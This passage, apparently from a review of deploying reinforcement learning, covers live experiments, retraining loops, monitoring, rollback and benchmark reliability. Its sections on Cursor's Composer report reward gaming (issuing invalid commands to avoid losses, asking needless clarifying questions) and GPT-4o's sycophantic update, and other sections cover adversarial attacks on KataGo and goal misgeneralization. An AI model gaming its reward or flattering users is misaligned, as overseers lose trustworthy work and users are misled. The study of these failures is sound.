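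*Online Matching* (2023) reports a test of this type on a large platform, with tens of millions of recent videos divided into ten slices. More videos reached viewers under the new system, but overall user engagement fell by 0.05 percent. The experiment measures these two effects in different units, so the company has to decide whether a larger catalogue is worth the lost engagement.

### Comparing products or hotels instead of customers

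An A/B test of prices would charge two customers different amounts for the same product at the same time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ruled this out on Tmall as illegal. Instead, they let their agent price some products and compared them with manager-priced products of the same brand and category that had similar past sales.

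The two sets still differ, so Liu and colleagues used difference-in-differences:

effect = (agent's products after − before) − (managers' products after − before)

Comparing how much each set of products changed removes any constant gap between the sets and any change that affects both equally. This method assumes that both sets would have changed by the same amount under the same pricing. To check this assumption, researchers compared two sets of products under one pricing policy for 30 days. The year-on-year changes in revenue per visitor were nearly identical, at 1.00 and 0.99 on a rescaled index.

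In one experiment, a deep Q-network chose discounts for 500 luxury products during a 15-day sale, while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. Liu and colleagues rescaled the figures to protect business data, with separate scales for revenue and profit:

| Result per visitor | Before the sale | During the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, agent | 0.04 | 0.22 | +0.18 |
| Revenue, managers | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.12 |
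| Profit, agent | 0.06 | 0.16 | +0.10 |
| Profit, managers | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The managers lost money because they cut some prices below cost. The agent's reward was profit per visitor, whereas the managers may have cared more about clearing stock, so the profit comparison favors the agent. The agent also brought in about 38 percent more revenue per visitor, which is harder to explain by a difference in goals.

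A second experiment covered everyday goods. On the same kind of year-on-year index, products under the Q-network scored about 5 and the managers' products scored 1. The index would show the same ratio if revenue per visitor had grown by 5 percent in a year under the Q-network and by 1 percent under the managers, so the scores don't mean that revenue was five times as high. The published figures don't include the actual growth, so we can tell that the Q-network's products did better but not by how much.

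Matching similar products also lets the two groups affect each other, as the shared drivers did. A shopper who sees a discount on one handbag may buy it instead of a similar one in the comparison group, and the sale is then counted twice, as a gain for the discounted group and a loss for the comparison group. Products that are more alike control better for changes in demand, but they also take sales from each other more easily.

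Randomly choosing which products to treat avoids some of the guesswork in matching. In *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019), researchers selected 390 slow-selling products at Tmall Supermarket and randomly assigned 40 of them to a learning algorithm. Revenue per customer increased more for those 40 than for the others on 26 of 30 days. This result is encouraging, but the days are not 30 independent tests, because the same 40 products were involved each time.

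The Chinese hotel chain faced the same restriction on prices, and its pilot covered only five hotels, drawn at random from ten candidates. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, used synthetic control, which compares each pilot hotel with a weighted mix of other hotels. For example, a mix of 60 percent hotel A and 40 percent hotel B might closely match a pilot hotel's past revenue per room. If A then earns 300 yuan per room and B earns 250, the mix predicts 280. If the pilot hotel earns 308, the estimated effect is 10 percent.

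The pilot ran at five hotels from March to June 2015, using mixes of 271 other Shanghai hotels for comparison. Rawat reports an 11.8 percent gain in revenue per available room, with a p-value of 0.009. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which repeats the calculation as if other hotels had been in the pilot and counts how often chance produces a gap as large. Average room rates rose by 5.9 percent and occupancy by 5.2 percent, but neither change was significant on its own. The pilot is good evidence of a gain at these hotels, but with only five of them, the size of the gain at the chain's other hotels remains very uncertain.

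DiDi combined the two methods after it launched its dispatcher throughout one large city in late December 2021, which left no drivers there for comparison. Performance improved by about 5.3 percent relative to a weighted mix of cities that still used conventional dispatch. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* attributes the difference from the earlier 1.34 percent partly to the tendency of switchbacks to miss long-term effects and partly to seasonal changes. The larger figure also describes an undisclosed mixture of measures in one city, after a short period that included the holidays. The switchback result is therefore the better estimate, even if carryover makes it somewhat too low.

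### Shadow running and staged rollout

Before a policy affects anyone, engineers can run it in shadow. The policy receives live data and computes its actions, but the incumbent stays in control. Engineers can see whether the policy responds in time, handles missing data and stays within its limits, and how often it disagrees with the incumbent. A shadow run cannot measure the reward the new policy would earn. For example, if a shadow dispatch policy would have sent a driver to a station but the incumbent sends her to a suburb, engineers don't observe the result of the station trip. The next decision also starts from the suburb, so the run doesn't test the shadow policy in the situations its own choices would create.

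In a staged rollout, the company gives the policy a small share of traffic and increases it as long as guardrail metrics stay within their limits. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), for instance, describes monitoring the total time people spent on a platform while a new system promoted recent content. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' waiting times and workloads and differences between regions, and having criteria for returning to the old system.

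The stages can also reveal interference. In the city with 100 drivers, suppose that riders with the new policy are always one and a half times as likely to get a car as the others:

| Riders with the new policy | Their chance of a car | Other riders' chance | Total rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 48% | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 100 |
| 90% | 52% | 34% | 100 |

At every stage, the A/B comparison shows the same 50 percent advantage. But the total never rises, and both groups do worse as the rollout expands. A team that watches only the difference between the groups would miss this.

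Li and colleagues propose a similar check for shared training data. If overall performance falls as more users move to the apparent winner, that algorithm is probably the wrong choice. In the video example, fewer people would remain in the exploring group, so the greedy algorithm would take longer to discover the better video.

### Why published gains may be too high

The four main cases report very different effects:

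| Case | Comparison | Incumbent | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | Switchback in about 4,000 regions | Fixed weight | 0.11% less courier time per delivery |
| DiDi | Switchback in five cities | Short-sighted matching | 1.34% more driver income |
| Hotels | Synthetic control for five hotels | Existing practice | 11.8% more revenue per available room |
| Tmall sale | Matched products | Managers' prices | About 38% more revenue per visitor |

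Percentage changes in courier time and in revenue are not directly comparable. Still, the largest gains come from the comparisons with the weakest controls and from the businesses where people had been setting prices by hand. Either factor could explain the larger gains, and four cases are too few to separate them.

DiDi's simulations show how much a new policy's measured gain can depend on the policy it is compared with. In City I, the new dispatcher raised driver income by 4.28 percent over short-sighted matching, but an earlier learned dispatcher had already raised it by 4.02 percent. In City II, the earlier dispatcher raised income by 1.96 percent and the new one by only 1.36 percent. A company already using the earlier dispatcher would have had little reason to switch in City I and some reason not to in City II.

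Selective publication inflates noisy results the most. Suppose many companies test policies that each bring a true gain of 0.5 percent, in experiments with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If they publish only statistically significant gains, they will publish about one test in six, and the average published gain will be about 1.25 percent, two and a half times the true gain. With a standard error of 0.1 points, nearly every test would reach significance, and the published average would be very close to the true gain. By this reasoning, DoorDash's small effects are probably less exaggerated than the hotels' large one.

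Precise measurement doesn't help if companies write only about the projects that worked. DiDi published its losses in small cities, but in a paper about a successful launch. Rawat finds few well-documented deployments, almost all from a handful of very large technology companies. Without a record of the policies that companies tested and abandoned, another company cannot use these cases to estimate how likely its own project is to succeed.

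## Changing conditions, retraining and hostile inputs after launch

A live experiment measures a policy only during the weeks the experiment runs. The policy may then stay in service for years, and it can fail in that time even if it passed every test. Customers and equipment change. Much of the data engineers use to retrain the policy comes from its own choices. Some people may also profit from finding situations it handles badly.

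### When the world drifts

Suppose an agent decides when a shopping app sends notifications. A marketing campaign may bring in many students, which changes the mix of users. Existing users may start to respond differently, perhaps because a rival app has made them tired of notifications. Engineers may also add a new type of message, which gives the agent an action it has never tried. Retraining on recent logs can adapt the agent to the first two changes once the logs contain enough examples. For the new message type, engineers must redesign the agent and decide how it should explore.

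Gazi and colleagues treat redesign as a normal part of using reinforcement learning with people. They describe a cycle in which the agent learns during deployment, and researchers analyse its data between deployments and use the findings to design the next version. They note that in digital health, a few years can change both the relationships between variables and the variables themselves. Physical systems can change too. For example, the temperature sensors in BCOOLER's cooling plants drifted.

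### The retraining loop

Most teams respond to drift by retraining on a schedule:

1. Serve: the current policy makes decisions, ideally with some exploration.
2. Log: the system records each state, action, probability and result.
3. Retrain: engineers update the policy on the new data, often together with older data.
4. Check: the new version goes through offline tests and sometimes a small live test.
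5. Replace: the new version takes over, and engineers keep the old one in case they need it.

Facebook and BCOOLER both retrained their policies daily, Facebook's being for notifications. According to *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, most industrial recommendation models are retrained once or several times a day. Oralytics, a trial of an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, updated its agent every Sunday. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*.

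A faster retraining loop adapts sooner, but it can learn only from results that arrive quickly. If engineers replace a policy every five hours, the new version can't learn whether people came back the next day unless the training data also includes older decisions. Frequent replacement also makes slow decline easy to miss. If each version is 0.2 percent worse than the last, each will probably pass a small test. After 20 versions, or about four days at five hours each, the policy is almost 4 percent worse. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

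### How a policy's own data corrects it

An agent that overrates an action will try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) measured how much this correction matters by training pairs of Q-learning agents on Atari games. The active agent played, and the passive agent learned from the same data in the same order but never chose an action during training. The passive agent generally did far worse. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average.

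In another experiment, the researchers froze a trained agent and let an identical copy continue learning from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The frozen agent nearly always took the action it rated highest, so the data contained few examples of other actions. The copy's value estimates for those rare actions drifted, and some rose high enough for the copy to choose them.

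The gap shrank substantially when the passive agent got 10 to 20 percent of its training data from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 percent. These proportions come from four games and may not apply to a recommender, but they suggest a problem for small live tests, because a new policy that serves 5 percent of users and trains on everyone's logs gets only about 5 percent of its data from its own choices.

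### How the loop can narrow what a policy tries

A policy's own data can also hide its mistakes, because the policy gets no results for items it doesn't show. Suppose a recommender shows one of three videos, A, B or C, to each of 1,000 visitors a day. Viewers click on A and B 10 percent of the time and on C 15 percent. The old policy favoured A. Every night, engineers retrain a policy that sets each video's share of the next day's showings in proportion to the square of its clicks, so the most-clicked videos get more than a proportional share.

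| Day | A shown | B shown | C shown | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 581 | 209 | 209 | 110 |
| 3 | 704 | 91 | 205 | 110 |
| 4 | 828 | 14 | 158 | 108 |
| 5 | 924 | 0 | 76 | 104 |
| 6 | 985 | 0 | 15 | 101 |

On the first day, A gets 50 clicks and the others get 30 each. Squaring these gives 2,500, 900 and 900, so A's share rises to 58 percent. By day 6 the recommender shows almost only A, though showing only C would bring in 150 clicks a day. The loop never corrects itself, because A does get the most clicks.

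Importance weights divide clicks by showings, which would have identified C on the first day. By day 6 it is nearly too late, because C has only 15 showings and about two clicks, and B has no showings.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses a related loop in which recommendations also push users' interests to extremes. In its mathematical model, a perfectly accurate recommender often does this quickly, so better predictions alone don't solve the problem. The best remedies it found were continuous random exploration and a continually growing pool of candidates.

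Google's field experiments support exploration, at least as a way to improve the catalogue. One test divided videos as well as users, and one version of a short-video recommender reserved some slots for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had enough positive responses, it had to compete normally. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* reports that after three months, about 50 percent more videos had passed each popularity threshold, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions, than without the reserved slots, so exploration had found major hits as well as minor ones. In a separate four-week test, hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. Together, these results suggest that exploration eventually benefits viewers, although neither test measured every step from exploration to satisfaction.

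### Retraining on live use at Cursor

The coding-tool company Cursor runs one of the fastest published loops. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

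0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 percent. Because the policy-gradient formula assumes data from the current policy, Cursor deployed each new version and collected its data within two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer.

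In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (the pieces of text the model reads and writes) from user interactions into rewards, then updates the model's weights. The new version must pass a set of coding tests without significant regressions before it goes to users. The cycle takes about five hours. Simulated coding tasks reproduce the computer well, but Cursor prefers live data because the programmer is much harder to simulate.

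In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Responses also arrived 10.3 percent faster. Cursor gives no confidence intervals, sample sizes or test dates, so it's hard to judge how precise these gains are.

The company also found two cases of reward gaming. At first, engineers discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of success on a hard task. Trying earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid command earns 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

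In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Engineers noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating riskier for the model because real users notice when they don't get what they need. Simulation does not avoid the problem, since Cursor reports that large numbers of synthetic tasks caused unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5. But the argument for live training depends on users penalizing the behaviour that harms them.

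OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Flattery is less likely to improve Cursor's measure of whether code survives than to earn a thumbs-up, but that measure could still reward code that works today and causes trouble next month.

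### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In these cases the reward was faulty, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralization" to describe an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

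Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

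Training on more levels doesn't help if the coin is always in the same place. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in a standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, which could then find them anywhere.

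In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. A shop's recommender could similarly learn to pursue product-page views if they nearly always led to purchases in its training data, and continue to do so after many more visitors start browsing without buying. Retraining would probably correct this, because the extra views in the logs would have earned no reward, but it would not help if the recommender was rewarded for page views themselves.

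### Adversarial attacks on Go programs

Unlike drift, which changes a policy's situation by accident, an adversary looks for the situations in which the policy does worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Each attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would play, but could not see the network's weights.

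The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained again and found a better attack, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule. Search means the number of positions that KataGo examines before each move.

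| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges these rings, typically estimating its own chance of winning at better than 99 percent until shortly before the capture. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its strength reflects the positions that arise in such games. This is another case of the coverage problem, since even a huge number of games contains little evidence about positions that neither player would choose to enter.

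KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defences by training new attackers against each. All three defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move:

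| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the attacker that won 42 percent of games needed 26 percent as much computing as its victim's training. But all three winning attacks were variations on the ring, which people can learn to avoid after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so a program that beats a known attacker may still lose to a new one. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because changing the network did not remove the weakness.

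A goal-misgeneralizing agent competently pursues the wrong goal, whereas KataGo still played to win but was incompetent in a few positions that an opponent could force. More varied training helped in both cases, but the Go defenders also had to anticipate an opponent who would look for whatever they left out. Finding such weak points before an opponent does takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defending. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing and searches for damaging game situations without training an attacker.

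### Exploits of systems in service

A Go expert who coauthored Wang and colleagues' paper learned the Go attack from game records and, without help from a computer, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so years of ordinary use are weak evidence that a policy has no serious flaw.

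Creators and advertisers have reasons to look for flaws in a recommender, and although they can't query its network directly, they can see how their own videos or adverts perform. When thousands of creators try different things and copy whatever works, they are in effect searching for weaknesses together. The content farms that Kuaishou had to hold back in OneRec may be an example, though they may just have produced cheap videos that the recommender happened to favour. Platforms have a reason to keep successful exploits quiet, since publishing one would invite imitation.

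All the demonstrations of goal misgeneralization above come from games. The problem would be hard to diagnose in a deployed system, because a fall in reward can have many causes and engineers can rarely run a test like moving the coin in a game to see what the agent does.

### What monitoring can catch

Since tests before launch can't cover every change, teams also monitor the policy in service. Each measure reveals some failures and misses others:

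| What to monitor | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of users, broken sensors | Familiar users who respond differently |
| Mix of actions | A narrowing loop, some reward gaming | Usual actions that no longer work |
| Constraint violations | Too many prompts, overheated water | Harms that nobody defined as violations |
| Results for each group | Losses hidden by the average | Groups too small to measure |
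| Difference from a group still on the old policy | A lost advantage | Harm that affects both groups |

A common index of input drift adds up, over all categories,

(current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

If evening visits made up 80 percent of the training data and now make up 60 percent, the index is (−0.2) × ln(0.75) + 0.2 × ln(2), or about 0.20. It would be zero if the shares had not changed. The index shows that the inputs have changed, but engineers still have to test whether the policy performs well on them.

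Averages can hide serious harm. If results improve by 1 percent for 95 percent of users and fall by 15 percent for the rest, the average still rises by 0.2 percent. Tracking the worst-served group would reveal the loss, but when there are many small groups, one will often look bad by chance. Teams therefore need to confirm a drop on new data before acting on it, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

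The Oralytics trial shows how a team can connect monitoring to action. Its agent decided twice a day whether to send each of 70 participants a prompt. Trella and colleagues sorted possible faults into three levels. Red faults threatened participants or the trial's data, such as by sending too many or too few prompts. Yellow faults interfered with the agent's ability to learn or personalize prompts. Both kinds triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green faults needed documenting so that researchers could account for them in later analysis.

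Fallbacks kept many faults from becoming urgent. Each time the agent ran, it produced a schedule for the full 70 days, so participants could still get prompts if a later request failed. If the agent could not choose actions, the software sent prompts with a probability of 50 percent. The agent also left malformed data out of its updates.

By spring 2024, the agent had caused no red faults. Automatic checks caught a yellow fault when growing enrolment pushed data requests over a limit and the agent could no longer see how people were using the app. Staff discovered another fault only because a dashboard showed that few participants had prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had stopped waiting for the agent's reply and sent some phones blank schedules. Trella and colleagues classed this fault as green because the agent itself was working, but the affected participants had stopped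 getting prompts, and monitoring the agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Rolling back

A team can decide before launch what will trigger a return to an earlier policy, such as a set number of constraint violations or a confirmed loss for any large group of users. If performance declines, the team can compare users on the new policy with those still on the old one. If both groups get 5 percent worse, conditions have probably changed, and going back won't help. If only the group on the new policy gets worse, that policy is the more likely cause.

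Numerical triggers would not have been enough for GPT-4o. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive user data. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

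After engineers restore an old policy, the faulty policy's decisions remain in the logs and can be used in the next round of retraining. Engineers need to know which version made each decision so that they can exclude or reweight the faulty policy's data. Trella and colleagues recommend saving every policy update along with the data and code that produced it.

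## How benchmark results compare with performance in service

Most reinforcement learning research is never deployed. Researchers test new algorithms on benchmarks, which are fixed, usually simulated tasks that other researchers can also run. According to Rawat, benchmarks focus research effort, make results comparable and expose failures that lead to new theory, but they are only simplified approximations of the settings where agents are deployed.

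A benchmark score is usually the average return over many episodes of one task, often the same task the agent trained on. An operator needs to know more than that. Suppose a plant is choosing between two learned policies and its incumbent controller:

| Controller | Average score | Score on the worst day | Limit violations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 20 | 6 |
| Policy B | 92 | 85 | 0 |
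| Incumbent | 91 | 84 | 0 |

Policy A would rank first on a benchmark, but a careful operator would consider only Policy B. Even then, Policy B's one-point gain over the existing system has to cover the cost of the engineers who maintain the new policy.

### Variation between training runs

The same algorithm can produce very different policies depending on its random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms.

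Suppose five runs of an algorithm score 400, 450, 500, 900 and 950. The average is 640, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 310 to 970, so another algorithm that averages 700 may be no better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues urged researchers to report confidence intervals even when they can complete only a few runs. They recommended the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The middle 95 percent of the recalculated scores form the interval. The interval reflects variation between runs, but it doesn't measure whether the task resembles real service.

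Evaluation practice in 2026 is uneven. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) wrote down their predictions and statistical tests before collecting the results for *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*. Matveev and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for differences of less than 1 percent between their music recommenders. Rawat considers it essential to release code and document seeds and settings, because small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm learns at all.

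### Standard tasks with realistic faults

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) added some of the difficulties of real systems to four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds each.

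Some difficulties had little effect on their own. Rewards could arrive dozens of steps late without much harm, except with the humanoid. The agents mostly learned to ignore extra inputs that contained only noise. Delays in observations or actions lowered scores much faster. Sensors that dropped out did more harm than sensors that briefly stuck at their last reading, perhaps because an old reading is closer to the truth than a default value.

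The researchers then combined the difficulties at three levels. At the easy level, observations and actions were three steps late and rewards ten. Sensors had a 1 percent chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and there was a little random noise. The machines also varied slightly between episodes; the pole's length, for example, could change by up to 10 percent. Each of these difficulties alone left the algorithms close to their best scores. The table shows D4PG's average scores, out of a maximum of 1,000:

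| Difficulties | Pole on cart | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did worse with the humanoid, where its score fell from 788 to 1 at the easy level. The four-legged robot's slightly higher score at the hard level is probably noise, since the standard deviations are above 120.

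These agents trained with the faults present, so the scores measure how much they could learn under those conditions. In a separate test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies without faults and then changed physical properties such as friction or limb length. Many of the policies failed completely.

The combined scores also leave out safety violations, which the researchers counted separately. They tried adding the limits to the reward:

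reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits satisfied

A larger α reduced violations, but too large a value quickly ruined performance on the task.

Another measure is the total return that an agent loses before its performance stabilizes, which a final score does not include. The loss is expressed in units of the best policy's return per episode. If the best policy returns 800 per episode and the agent averages 400 over its first 1,000 episodes, it has lost the equivalent of 500 episodes under the best policy. DMPO lost more than D4PG on all four tasks.

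Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used general-purpose algorithms without adapting them to these faults. They suggest that networks with memory could cope better with bad sensors. The tests also included no conventional controller, so an operator can't learn from them whether the performance of the controller already in use would have dropped just as much.

### An advantage that depended on the comparator

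Khilji and colleagues compared learned and conventional controllers under similar disturbances in cloud computing. Service orchestration is the work of deciding how many copies of a program to run and which machines should do which jobs. Most operators use hand-tuned rules for this, although researchers have reported large simulated gains from reinforcement learning for about a decade. The study re-tested three influential systems:

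- DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs.
- Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another.
- An autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues adjusts the number and size of a service's copies.

Each system faced three disturbances: out-of-date measurements, a workload with more very large jobs, and small hostile changes to the policy's inputs. This gave nine predictions, each that the learned policy would do worse under a disturbance than a conventional controller supplied with its code. For each prediction, the researchers made 30 paired runs, in which both controllers faced the same workload, and calculated

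difference = conventional controller's cost − learned policy's cost

A positive difference means the learned policy performed better. Pairing removes the noise caused by differences between workloads. The researchers also corrected for the increased risk of a false positive from running nine tests.

The autoscaler's largest advantage over the simple threshold controller included in its code came when measurements were ten seconds old. The threshold controller adds copies of the service when existing copies are busy and removes them when they are idle. With old measurements, it keeps adding copies after there are enough, then removes too many when the measurements show idle copies. It swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the service was repeatedly overloaded.

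Operators would be more likely to use something like the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed orchestration system. Its basic rule is

new number of copies = current number × measured utilisation / target utilisation

so four copies at 75 percent utilisation become six if the target is 50 percent. It ignores deviations of less than 10 percent and waits five minutes before removing copies, which prevents most of the swings. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller and repeated the runs:

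| Condition | Difference from the threshold controller | Difference from the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −86 | −32 |
| Measurements 10 seconds old | +965 | +23 |
| More very large jobs | −106 | −52 |
| Hostile changes to inputs | −91 | −37 |

The learned autoscaler's advantage with old measurements fell from 965 cost units to 23, and the Kubernetes-style controller had a lower cost in every other condition. Across eight configurations of that controller, this advantage never exceeded 62 units, and it disappeared whenever the target utilisation was 60 percent or more.

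The cost function also hid a difference in how often the controllers changed the number or size of copies, because it gave these changes a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for meeting service targets. Without any disturbance, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes per run, while the threshold controller made 56. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 made the threshold controller's advantage about five times as large. Khilji and colleagues therefore recommend reporting overloads, missed targets and the number of changes separately, so that operators can decide how much each matters.

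Khilji and colleagues could not check the 21 percent improvement reported for the Decima scheduler. The original paper measured it against tuned conventional methods on a 25-machine cluster. The released code has a simulator instead of that cluster, and it lacks a runnable version of one of the strongest methods in the original comparison. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima in full with this code and found a 3 percent improvement over the best conventional scheduler it included, which neither confirms nor refutes the original figure. Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that they wrote themselves, in all four conditions.

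### Why seven failed predictions do not show robustness

Seven of the nine predicted failures of learned policies did not occur. Khilji and colleagues don't conclude that the policies were robust, because several of the conventional controllers were failing too. For example, the autoscaler passed the test with old measurements only because the threshold controller did so badly.

DeepRM's test had a similar flaw. The way the researchers simulated delayed measurements left the conventional method it was compared with doing nothing in 68.6 percent of the affected steps. DeepRM's advantage shrank by 63 percent when the delay was simulated differently. The two predictions that came true were also uninformative, because both concerned the autoscaler, which was already behind before any disturbance.

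Other results depended on details of the test. Decima beat a simple static scheduler by a wide margin at the main delay setting, but at a smaller delay the static scheduler won 24 of 30 runs. When the workload included more very large jobs, Decima did better on average but won only 16 of 30 runs. The hostile inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70 percent of states, but DeepRM kept its overall advantage, and the researchers could not explain why.

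This caution is clearly justified for the autoscaler. Decima's wins over a stronger scheduler are some evidence that it tolerates disturbances, at least at the levels tested. However, all of the tests were run in simulators, which leave out effects such as programs competing for the same hardware.

### A randomised trial of video streaming

A field trial tested the simulated results for video streaming. For *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several algorithms. Viewers did not know which algorithm they had.

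The video arrives in two-second chunks, and the algorithm picks one of ten versions of each. A larger version usually looks better but takes longer to download. If the viewer's buffer of downloaded video runs out, playback stalls.

The trial compared five algorithms. The simplest, buffer-based control, allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller. Pensieve is a reinforcement learning policy trained in simulation. Two planners use model predictive control and estimate connection speed from recent chunks, and one is more cautious than the other. Fugu, which the researchers designed, uses a similar planner but predicts download times with a neural network. They trained that network on Puffer's own records using supervised learning, so Fugu is not a reinforcement learning system.

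The main comparison covered 13.1 years of viewing in 2019. Picture quality is SSIM, one of the measures from the video compression tests, on a decibel scale:

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| Planner | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Cautious planner | 0.12% | 16.01 |

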